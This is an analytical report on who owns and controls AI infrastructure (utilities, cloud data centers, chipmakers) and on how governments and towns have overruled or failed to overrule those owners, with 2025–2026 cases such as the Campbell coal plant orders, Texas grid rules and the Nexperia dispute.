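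None of these cut-offs came close to stopping a whole economy, whereas a power cut might stop an AI-run one. In 1973 the world lost less than a tenth of its oil supply, and China could still buy ordinary chips throughout the chip cut-off.

Chinese engineers could work on replacing Nvidia's chips while the ban was in force because they didn't run on those chips themselves. AI engineers would run on chips and electricity. If a fab owner refused to sell them new chips, they could use the ones they already had to design their own, but if a grid owner cut their power and they had no generators, they would have to stop work.

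## Who owns and controls the infrastructure: firms, states and individuals

The governments that cut off oil, rare earths and chips could give the order themselves. It is harder to say who could give such an order at a power company or a cloud business, because the people who collect the dividends often do not decide what the company does.

### Power companies

Most Americans buy electricity from investor-owned utilities. In 2017 there were 168 of them, serving 72% of customers, according to the US Energy Information Administration. Nearly 2,000 public utilities, most of them owned by towns, and about 800 customer-owned cooperatives served almost all the rest, and these proportions change slowly.

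The company that owns the local wires can disconnect a customer, but a company that owns a power plant may not be able to. In Texas and much of the Northeast, plants sell into a shared market, and if an owner refuses to run one plant, others make up the difference. The organization that balances a regional grid may own none of its plants or lines. One such organization, PJM, directs power stations across 13 states and Washington, D.C., and can order utilities to cut customers off in an emergency.

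China's central government owns or controls nearly all of the country's power system. State Grid, which it wholly owns, supplied more than 1.1 billion people in 2025. China Southern Power Grid, which it also controls, covers five southern provinces, and the largest generating companies are state firms too. The government could refuse to supply power without having to persuade shareholders.

Gulf governments also keep control of their power companies while selling some of the shares. Dubai kept 82% of its electricity and water company when it listed the rest in April 2022. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund held about three-quarters of the country's main power company in 2025. In Abu Dhabi, the ruling family is involved in both power and computing. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother, chairs MGX, a state-backed fund that invests in AI, and G42, which is building a large group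 of data centers for OpenAI and others but needs American chips to fill them.

### Data centers and their tenants

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned the most, about a quarter. The estimate leaves out some chips, and Epoch AI assigns a significant minority of the total to owners it hasn't fully identified.

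Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that almost three-quarters of advanced AI clusters were located in the United States in May 2025, and that less than 5% of high-performance AI computing was in the European Union. South Korea had no publicly known large cluster, although its companies make most of the memory that such clusters need.

The companies that use the most computing often own very little of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing each leading AI developer was using in December 2025, measured in equivalents of one Nvidia H100 chip. OpenAI used the most, about 1.7 million (plausible range 1.25 million to 2.2 million), and Anthropic used about 1.2 million. Both rent nearly all of it from cloud companies.

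If one cloud company refused to serve a leading AI developer, the developer might still get computing elsewhere by outbidding other customers, since Epoch AI thinks most AI computing probably doesn't go to the leading developers. But Epoch also expects these developers to take a much larger share within a few years. They would then have fewer customers to outbid, and a cloud company's refusal would be harder to get around.

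Several firms can share control of one data center. At OpenAI's site in Abilene, the developer Crusoe put up the buildings with money from the investment firm Blue Owl. Oracle rents the buildings and runs the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Oracle could cut off OpenAI's access within minutes. Blue Owl would first have to break a lease with Oracle, and Blue Owl's investors cannot cut off anyone.

Investment funds have bought many data centers. Blackstone paid about $10 billion for the operator QTS in 2021. In October 2025 a group that included MGX, Nvidia, Microsoft and BlackRock's fund manager Global Infrastructure Partners agreed to buy another operator, Aligned, for $40 billion. The same month, state regulators allowed Global Infrastructure Partners and a Canadian pension fund to buy a Minnesota electric utility. The fund manager will therefore have a say in both power and data centers, though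 only in a few places. Such funds want steady rent and usually sign long leases, which leave them little freedom to refuse service to tenants.

### Chip factories and the governments that own parts of them

TSMC's share of contract chipmaking (making chips that other companies design) has kept rising, from 71% of revenue in the second quarter of 2025 to 75% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights*. The research firm TrendForce puts it at 72.5% for the second quarter of 2026, according to *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準*, a Taiwanese press report from UDN. By TrendForce's count, China's three big contract chipmakers together held 8.5%, down from 9.7% in 2022, despite their new factories.

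Governments hold shares in all the main chipmakers:

| Company | Share of contract chipmaking, Q3 2026 | Government stake | Who can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 75% | Taiwan's National Development Fund, about 6% (early 2025), with one board seat | Managers and the board |
| Samsung | 6% | South Korea's public pension fund, between 7% and 8% (2025) | The Lee family, through other Samsung companies |
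| SMIC | 5% | Chinese state-backed holders, roughly a fifth (end of 2023) | Formally nobody; in practice probably the state |
| GlobalFoundries | 3% | Abu Dhabi's fund Mubadala, about four-fifths (early 2025) | Abu Dhabi |
| Intel | Too small to list | United States, about 10% (August 2025) | Managers and the board |

Intel mostly makes its own chips, so it hardly appears in rankings of contract chipmakers, though it may still be an alternative for some buyers. Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometer chips, the newest generation, on the market in early 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). TSMC's market share still grew.

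The size of a shareholder's stake is a poor guide to how much control the shareholder has. The United States got its Intel shares in exchange for $8.9 billion, mostly grants that Intel was already due to receive, and agreed to take no board seat and to vote with the board on most matters. The Lee family controls Samsung through a block of about a fifth of the shares. Lee Jae-yong, Samsung's chairman, personally owned less than 2% in 2025, and Samsung companies that the family controls held much of the rest of the block.

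ASML, the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, has no controlling shareholder, and the Dutch government owns none of it. A foundation set up to protect the company can buy special shares to block a hostile takeover. SK Hynix took about 56% of high-bandwidth memory revenue in 2025, according to UBS estimates reported by the Mexican business magazine Expansión.

### Who can give the order

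When a company has thousands of shareholders and none of them owns much of it, managers usually control it. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means made this argument in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), after finding that managers controlled 44% of the 200 largest American companies outside finance.

Suppose you own 0.1% of a power company and believe that a different policy would make it worth $1 billion more. Your share of the gain would be $1 million, but a campaign to replace the directors would cost you $5 million. You would lose $4 million even if the campaign succeeded. Almost every other shareholder is in the same position, so the directors stay.

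Index funds hold larger blocks, but they own shares in nearly every company and rarely try to run one. Each block may also be under less unified control than it appears. Vanguard reported control over about 186 million Meta shares in February 2024 but none in March 2026, because its subsidiaries will report their holdings separately after a reorganization.

Dual-class shares let founders control a company while owning a small part of it. The company sells the public shares with one vote each, and the founders keep shares that usually have ten. In a company with 100 shares, a founder who holds 10 of the ten-vote shares has 100 votes against the public's 90, but gets only 10% of the dividends. With ten votes per share, any stake above one-eleventh, or about 9.1%, gives the founder a majority.

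Many investors dislike unequal voting rights. CII (2026), an American association of pension funds and other large investors, objected to them in a letter to SpaceX, citing the principle of "one share, one vote." Companies going public still use them. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing to sell shares creates five classes of common stock, only one of which the public can buy.

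### Meta under Mark Zuckerberg

Mark Zuckerberg owns less than a seventh of Meta but holds a majority of its votes. Meta had 2,196 million one-vote shares and 342 million ten-vote shares in April 2026, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). Its directors and officers held 341.8 million of the ten-vote shares, according to its *Proxy Statement* (2026), and almost all of those are Zuckerberg's. Together they make up about 13.5% of the company and carry 61% of the votes. He could sell about a third of his stake and still have a majority of the votes.

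Meta's other shareholders can propose changes, but they can't pass one that Zuckerberg opposes. In May 2026 shareholders voted on a proposal to give every share one vote. The board recommended rejecting it, arguing that the present structure lets the company focus on the long term. Even if every ordinary share had supported the proposal, it would have had only 39% of the votes. Zuckerberg's advantage was larger at the meeting because many ordinary shareholders didn't take part. Based on the attendance figures in a later filing by Meta (2026), the ten-vote shares carried about 66% of the votes present.

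Meta uses most of its computing itself, so Zuckerberg has few outside customers to cut off. But the company has withheld its services before. In February 2021 it blocked news on Facebook in Australia in protest at a planned law that would have made it pay publishers. The government amended the law within days and Meta restored the news. Meta also blocked news in Canada in August 2023, but didn't get what it wanted.

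Meta can control a data center without owning most of it. In October 2025 it sold 80% of Hyperion, its huge project in Louisiana, to funds that Blue Owl manages. Meta kept 20%, oversees the construction and will rent the whole site.

A founder with most of a company's votes but few of its shares may accept a price cut that a sole owner would reject. The grid owner in the earlier example went without inspectors because they were worth 15 a day to it but would have required a price cut of 20. Suppose instead that a company owns the grid, and its founder has 13.5% of the shares, most of the votes, and personally values the inspectors at 15. He bears only 2.7 of the 20, so he takes the deal, and the other shareholders lose 17.3. They could sue him for neglecting their interests, though they might have trouble proving it.

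Founders like this are therefore the private owners most likely to use their leverage for something besides money, which could be good or bad depending on the founder.

### The Colossus data centers under Elon Musk

On February 2, 2026, SpaceX acquired Musk's AI company xAI, and with it Colossus, the group of data centers xAI built around Memphis. Musk controlled both companies, so he kept control of Colossus.

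When SpaceX filed to sell shares to the public in May 2026, Musk held 12.3% of the one-vote shares and 93.6% of the ten-vote shares, which gave him 85.1% of the votes, according to investingLive (2026). These figures imply that he owned about half of the company. The ten-vote shares also elect a majority of the board, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Fund overseers point out in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026) that only holders of the ten-vote shares can remove Musk, so he cannot be removed without his own votes.

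Anthropic rents computing at Colossus from SpaceX, a competitor. It has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for three years, according to Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto*. By September 2026, Google was also renting computing from SpaceX.

Musk has the authority to cut Anthropic off, but doing so would be expensive. The contract is worth $15 billion a year. SpaceX's total revenue in 2025 was $18.67 billion, and it lost $4.94 billion, largely because of its spending on AI, according to Reuters' *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO*. Musk would bear about half of the lost income, a much larger share than Zuckerberg would in his place, and Anthropic could sue for breach of contract.

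In September 2022 Ukraine asked Elon Musk to switch on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, near Russian-occupied Sevastopol so that it could attack the Russian fleet there. He declined, saying later that SpaceX would have been complicit in a major act of war. He could make this decision about a military operation in a war between two states alone, without consulting shareholders.

But Musk doesn't control everything that Colossus needs. The first site gets its grid power from Memphis's city-owned utility, which buys it from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned corporation. On-site turbines reduce the risk of that dependence, but they need gas from someone else's pipeline.

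### Microsoft, which nobody controls

Each Microsoft share carries one vote. The company's two largest shareholders in 2025 were the fund managers Vanguard and BlackRock, which together held about a sixth of the shares. Managers have a lot of freedom as long as the business does well, but the board can dismiss the chief executive, and shareholders can replace the board.

Small shareholders occasionally make a difference. The investment fund ValueAct owned less than 1% of Microsoft in 2013 when it pressed for changes. Steve Ballmer, then chief executive, announced his retirement that August, and ValueAct won the right to a board seat. ValueAct had this influence because larger shareholders were also unhappy and wanted a higher share price.

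In September 2025, Microsoft's managers also shut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defense ministry, after newspapers reported that Israeli military intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Shareholders didn't vote on the decision, and employees had been protesting for months, so workers probably influenced it more than owners did. The unit had reportedly moved the recordings elsewhere by then, as one would expect of a customer that can copy its files and switch providers.

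Founders' voting power varies widely across the five companies with 71% of AI computing, from Meta at the high end to Microsoft at the low end. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held just over half of the votes at its parent company in 2025. Larry Ellison held about 40% at Oracle, enough to decide most shareholder votes in practice. Jeff Bezos held less than 10% at Amazon.

### Companies that supply themselves

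AI and cloud companies are now buying infrastructure that other owners could withhold from them. In December 2025 Google's parent agreed to pay $4.75 billion for Intersect, which develops power plants alongside data centers. An affiliate of xAI bought a former power station in Mississippi in 2025 to supply its second Memphis site. Others have signed contracts instead. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy 20 years of output from a reactor at Three Mile Island that Constellation Energy is restarting. The contract secures the power, but Constellation still owns the reactor and can shut it down.

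According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, about three-quarters of Google's computing runs on chips it designed itself, while the other big cloud companies rely mostly on Nvidia. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also design their own chips but depend on them less.

A company that takes these steps still depends on a fab. Google designs its chips, but TSMC makes them. In the earlier example, the business and the separate owners of its grid, data center and fab got 25 each. If the business builds its own power plant and data center, only it and the fab owner are left, and each gets 50, ignoring construction costs. The fab owner gains 25 without doing anything, the same amount the business gains by spending a great deal of money.

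Real fabs don't charge half of what their customers earn, so this exaggerates. Still, Counterpoint Research lists higher prices as one reason contract chipmakers' revenue grew in the third quarter of 2026. As AI companies stop depending on utilities and landlords, some of the leverage goes to them and some to the suppliers they can't replace.

Small AI companies without their own power or chips will have fewer independent suppliers to turn to.

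### How many would have to act together

| Layer | Main controllers | Type of holder | How many must refuse for it to bite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, United States | Owners of local wires | Investor-owned firms, towns, cooperatives | One for a site without generators; dozens for the whole industry |
| Power, China | State Grid, China Southern Power Grid | Central government | One |
| Power, Gulf states | State power companies | Ruling families | One in each country |
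| Data centers | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle | Founders at two, a dominant founder at one, managers at two | One for a tenant with nowhere to go; about five for everyone |
| AI chip design | Nvidia; Google for its own use | Dispersed shareholders, with a founder in charge of Nvidia | One, for almost everyone except Google |
| Advanced chips | TSMC | Dispersed shareholders and a small state stake | One |
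| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Two Korean family groups, one dispersed firm | One for a shortage; three for a stop |
| Lithography machines | ASML | Dispersed shareholders | One |

In the United States, control is most divided among the owners who could do damage fastest. Hundreds of separate owners control the power lines, and a company that loses one data center can move work to another. ASML and TSMC could each refuse to supply customers without anyone else's cooperation, but the harm would build up slowly.

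Some writers on AI treat its owners as one group. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, call the concentration of wealth and power in the big AI companies the greatest existential risk that society faces. They argue that OpenAI and Anthropic are on the same side politically, even though political groups linked to the two companies have spent millions on opposite sides of American elections. They may well be right about lobbying, since both companies would rather not pay a heavy tax on computing. Some of the big AI companies also own parts of others. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after a restructuring in October 2025, and Google held about 14% of Anthropic earlier that year.

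Shared political interests don't make a joint refusal likely. Each owner who refuses sends business to the others, as SpaceX showed when it rented computing to a direct competitor. The owners also want different things. A utility's managers want a steady return and can lose their jobs for giving it up. Musk and Zuckerberg can pursue their own convictions, which may have little in common. Beijing wants Chinese AI to succeed and would have no reason to help American owners restrain it. Memphis might care most about its air quality.

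In the United States, a single owner may be able to block an AI company, usually over one site or one kind of part, but the company can often build or buy an alternative. The Chinese state comes closest to acting as a single owner of the infrastructure. It controls the grids, the largest power producers and, through its holdings, much of the chip industry. But China's cloud companies are mostly private, and if the state withheld infrastructure, it would be cutting off an industry it is spending heavily to build.

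## Whether governments and local communities can overrule the owners

Outside China and the Gulf, governments own little of the power, computing and chip industries, but they can still give the owners orders. If a minister can make a power company reconnect a customer, the company gains little leverage from being able to cut customers off, and the customer is better off lobbying the minister. On this view, whoever can command the owner has the final say, and that is usually a state. For example, Nvidia wanted to sell its best chips to China, but the US government blocked the sales with export controls.

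Others think governments need a few companies too much to order them around. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) calls the big technology companies "pseudo-governments" that make rules in their own interest. Just Security warns that a handful of companies, and sometimes a single person, can withdraw a country's access to AI at will, but it also expects governments to turn the AI companies on their own territory into tools of foreign policy. Both could happen, because a company may be able to resist a foreign government but not its own.

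### An order to keep a power plant open

In 2021 Consumers Energy, a Michigan utility, announced that it would close its J.H. Campbell coal plant early, and the state's regulators approved the plan the next year. The company expected the plan to save its customers $600 million by 2040. The plant was due to close on May 31, 2025, but on May 23 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, ordered it to stay open. He relied on section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the secretary make power plants generate electricity in an emergency. Congress passed it in 1935 with wartime shortages in mind, according to the law firm Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE's Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026). In a later order, the Department of Energy told Consumers and the regional grid operator to "take all measures necessary" to comply.

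Consumers Energy obeyed the Trump administration's order to keep its west Michigan coal plant running, which cost the company little because a federal regulator had agreed that customers across the Midwest should share the extra cost, according to WVPE's *Trump administration issues third order to keep west Michigan coal plant running* (2025). In court, the company's lawyer defended its right to recover that money, Canary Media reported, while Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and several environmental groups opposed the order.

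The challengers to the federal orders keeping Michigan's Campbell coal plant open won in court on September 11, 2026. Three appeals court judges ruled unanimously that there had been no emergency, and one of them, Cornelia Pillard, called the emergency power "a narrow, last-resort backstop." By then the orders had cost about $259 million, according to CBS News' *Federal court rejects Trump order keeping west Michigan coal plant open*. The plant stayed open after the ruling. The Energy Department asked the full court to rehear the case, and in November Energy Secretary Chris Wright issued his seventh order for Campbell, according to CBS News' *Defying court order, Energy Department forces Michigan coal plant to stay open past retirement*. That order runs until February 12, 2027, more than 20 months after the planned closing date.

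The government could therefore impose its decision within days, while its opponents needed almost 16 months to get a ruling that had no immediate effect. That speed weakens an owner who hopes to gain something by shutting off power. In the grid example, the business had backup fuel for 20 days and needed 300 days to build its own plant, so the owner's refusal to supply power cost the business 28,000. If a government orders the owner to restore the supply after 50 days, the refusal costs the business 3,000. If the order takes effect within 20 days, the business loses only its fuel.

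The court's ruling probably wouldn't protect such an owner either. The judges said immediate intervention might have been appropriate if the department had identified a concrete supply problem likely to cause a blackout, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *Court strikes down Trump order keeping Michigan coal plant open*. A power company that deliberately blacked out a region would fit that description much better than Campbell did. But cutting off a single data center would leave more electricity for everyone else, which is hard to call a shortage. The data center would have to rely on its contract and state rules about whom a utility must serve.

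Campbell is also an easy test of whether owners will obey. Consumers Energy wanted to close the plant to save money, and it cared less about closing it once other people were paying to keep it open. No one yet knows how well an emergency order would work on an owner who refused on principle.

### Orders to disconnect in Texas

Texas has given itself the power to cut off large electricity users. Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, which the governor signed in June 2025, requires utilities to be able to cut the supply to large new customers during "firm load shed," the deliberate blackouts that keep a grid from collapsing. Utilities must install any equipment this requires before they connect the customer. The rule covers customers that connect to the high-voltage grid after 2025, except critical industrial and natural gas sites.

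Another provision lets the state's main grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), have new sites of 75 MW or more either run their backup generators or use less power when it has nearly run out of reserves to buy. This applies to sites whose generators can meet at least half of their demand. Regulators have until the end of 2026 to write the detailed rules. By August they had finished two of the five sets, according to POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*.

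A faster example came during a winter storm in January 2026, when ERCOT asked the federal government for authority over backup generators at data centers and other large customers and got it the same day. The Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) records that ERCOT could order the generators to run as a last resort until just before midnight on January 27. In an emergency, the government may therefore decide when a data center runs its backup generators.

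These powers are for shortages. ERCOT couldn't lawfully use them to make a data center accept safety inspectors, for example, or to help a utility in a dispute over prices. But the switches will already be in place, and a later legislature could allow the state to use them for other reasons. That would be much easier than having to install them over the owners' objections.

### The pause on new connections

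Texas has used its power over grid connections to press data centers for information. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told the state's utility regulator and ERCOT to audit every data center seeking a connection before approving any more. Abbott (2026) wrote that some data centers had failed to answer a survey of their water and power use that state law required, and that any project that didn't cooperate with the audit "must be denied." The same day, ERCOT stopped work on its first group study of large users. It also stopped letting data centers of 75 MW or more switch on, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*.

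The audit had more than 250 questions, on topics including tax breaks, water, noise and who controlled each project. By early December, 95% of the projects had responded, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). By the Carnegie estimates, even a three-month delay costs an owner far more than filling in a long form. ERCOT then asked the developers of more than 400 projects to let it publish their answers, without penalizing those who refused. Only six projects had agreed by December 3. Many of the others may have had good reasons, such as not wanting to reveal their exact locations, but the difference in response suggests that the threat of a penalty had a large effect on the audit.

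The governor got his information in about four months, but the developers were still waiting for grid connections. Abbott's separate halt to environmental permits, ordered in September, ended in mid-November, and soon afterwards SpaceX got an air permit for a $24 billion data center, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. As of November 28, there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted the grid pause. Abbott had lost his bid for re-election by then, and the incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised to keep data center approvals on hold until the legislature passes stricter laws.

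Companies can sometimes avoid Texas's pause on data center grid connections. It may not apply in the roughly 50 counties outside ERCOT's grid, or to sites that make all their own electricity and never connect, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). On-site power therefore gives a company some independence from the governor as well as from the utility. The pause did not affect data centers already running.

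### Two governments and one chipmaker

Each power plant or data center is in one place, under one government. A chip company may have factories in several countries, and then more than one government can give it orders.

Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act against it, the first time any minister had used the 1952 law. The order barred Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, business activities or staff for a year, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Karremans could block or reverse company decisions, while ordinary production continued. He acted because of "serious governance shortcomings" that he thought could cost Europe important technical knowledge (Government of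 the Netherlands, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*, 2025). In a separate case, an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng.

China responded on October 4 by blocking exports of Nexperia's finished products. The company does much of its final assembly in China, so the block soon threatened to stop car factories in several countries. China eased the block after talks, and Karremans suspended his order on November 19, 50 days after giving it. He called China's steps to restore supplies "a show of goodwill," according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025). Jiemian reported that China's commerce ministry called the suspension only "a first step" and wanted the order withdrawn completely.

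China came out ahead in the dispute over the order, but the Dutch didn't lose everything. Zhang remained suspended after the minister backed down, because a court had removed him, according to Just Auto's *Dutch government lifts controls on Nexperia*. Deliveries had not fully recovered.

Nexperia needed both its head office, which Karremans could command, and its assembly plants, which Beijing could command, to deliver its usual products, so each government had something close to a veto over the company. Karremans seems to have known that his authority had limits. NL Times' *New evidence* describes a letter in which he worried that the company might ignore his order and move crucial processes out of Europe. A company that spreads its factories across borders to escape any one government could end up answering to several.

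The Dutch government backed down to another state in the Nexperia case, so I don't think the case shows that states can't coerce the firms they depend on. If Nexperia's assembly plants had been in Rotterdam, it is hard to see what the company could have done to resist.

### Owners who refused a state

Companies have also made decisions that governments had to accept. When Musk declined in 2022 to switch on Starlink near Sevastopol, Ukraine could do nothing about it. SpaceX controls service area by area from the United States, where Ukraine has no authority, and no other satellite network could have done the same job. Just Security calls the episode "a preview of the leverage that AI dependency creates for private companies."

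The US government could have overruled Musk. He said a year later that he would have switched Starlink on if the American president had ordered him to, but that no order came. In 2023 the US Defense Department began paying for Starlink service in Ukraine under a contract, which gave the government a direct interest in keeping it running.

Similar reasons allowed Microsoft to withdraw services from an Israeli military unit in 2025. The unit was using Microsoft's computers and had accepted the company's terms, which forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. Israel could not order an American company to keep a customer, and the US government didn't try to.

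In both cases, an American company refused a foreign government and its own government did not intervene. Neither case is much evidence of whether a company could refuse Washington, and the Campbell order and the chip export controls suggest that most companies would comply and then argue about the cost. Governments that don't host the companies they rely on are in a weaker position. Canada has committed $2 billion to its own AI infrastructure, but American cloud providers subject to American law still run key facilities there, according to Just Security.

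### Towns that say no

Towns and counties can often refuse a company like Microsoft a building site, though they can't command it. Local opposition blocked or delayed 75 data center projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, roughly as many projects as in all of 2025, according to a Data Center Watch count cited by Brookings.

That count probably overstates the damage, partly because it combines canceled projects with ones that were only delayed. Developers also apply in more places than they mean to build. Suppose a developer wants one $2 billion data center and applies in five towns, four of which refuse. The count would include four blocked projects worth $8 billion, even though the developer built everything it wanted. If each town had a 60% chance of refusing, independently of the others, all five would refuse only about 8% of the time, though the real chance may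 be higher because towns copy each other. Many proposals also seem to be speculative. In September, ERCOT excluded 373 projects, with about 302 GW of demand, from its first group study.

Schneier and Sanders think local campaigns mostly defeat early, speculative proposals, while well-funded developers get through. Saline Township in Michigan, which has about 3,000 people, voted against a data center for OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued, the township settled, and construction went ahead. A small town pays its lawyers out of local taxes, and a developer facing a delay that would cost hundreds of millions of dollars can afford to outspend it many times over.

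The power to block construction is weaker than the power to shut down a running site, even when the town wins in court. The developer loses some time and whatever it spent on plans, but it can build somewhere else. That loss is usually far smaller than the loss from having the power cut at a running site. The town also loses its veto once it gives permission. After the building is up, the town can enforce its noise rules, but it usually can't switch anything off.

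A town could therefore get more by bargaining before construction and writing the terms into the permit. A town that owns its electric utility is in a stronger position still, because it supplies the site for as long as the site needs the grid. The Texas law protects this position by barring the state's utility regulator from limiting the service conditions that city-owned utilities and cooperatives can impose on large users. Memphis also owns the utility that supplies a data center, Colossus, though the city would have to honor its contracts.

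Higher levels of government can side with either communities or owners. A developer refused by one town can easily turn to another, but a statewide pause rules out most of those alternatives. However, Schneier and Sanders point out that the Trump administration has signaled that it is willing to override states' objections to AI infrastructure and to use federal land, where a township's zoning vote might have little effect.

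### When AI does the government's work

All of these orders went to people, who mostly obeyed. Consumers' staff kept burning coal, ERCOT's engineers stopped approving connections, and Zhang left his office. A government in an AI-run economy might have to send such orders to AI systems, or use AI systems to enforce them.

Just Security expects AI to become part of power grids, finance, health care, logistics and defense. A government that depended on one company's AI for all of these would find it hard to punish that company. The grid owner had the same problem when its customer supplied the AI that ran the grid, and Carvalho's scenario of a national strike by AI companies is an extreme version of it.

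Governments can take some steps in advance to protect themselves from being cut off. France's defense ministry has hired Mistral, a French company, to build AI that keeps military intelligence on French servers. France and the United Arab Emirates have agreed on a 1 GW data center in France for the Emirates, with "virtual data embassies" in both countries. Just Security doubts that more than a handful of countries could supply all of their own AI. It recommends that the others make themselves indispensable to some part of the supply chain, so that anyone who cut them off would suffer too. The Netherlands has such an asset in ASML, but its experience with Nexperia suggests that having one chokepoint doesn't protect a country from someone else's.

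Trammell's worry about a robotic army applies to control of power plants and data centers as well as to revolts. If machines guarded these sites, an owner could not resist a government order for long unless the machines obeyed the owner, in which case the government could not enforce it. Kulveit and Davidson disagree over whether a government's AI systems would serve its leaders or the institution, which matters here too. A system that served the institution might check an energy secretary's order against the law before carrying it out, and the Campbell plant might then have closed on time.

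As long as governments need voters, voters have some control over these facilities. Texans of both parties fought data centers in 2026, and both candidates for governor eventually promised to restrain them, though Abbott may have lost for other reasons. If Holmes's argument is right, a government that depended on revenue from AI companies and used machines for policing would have less reason to pause a project because a county was running short of water.
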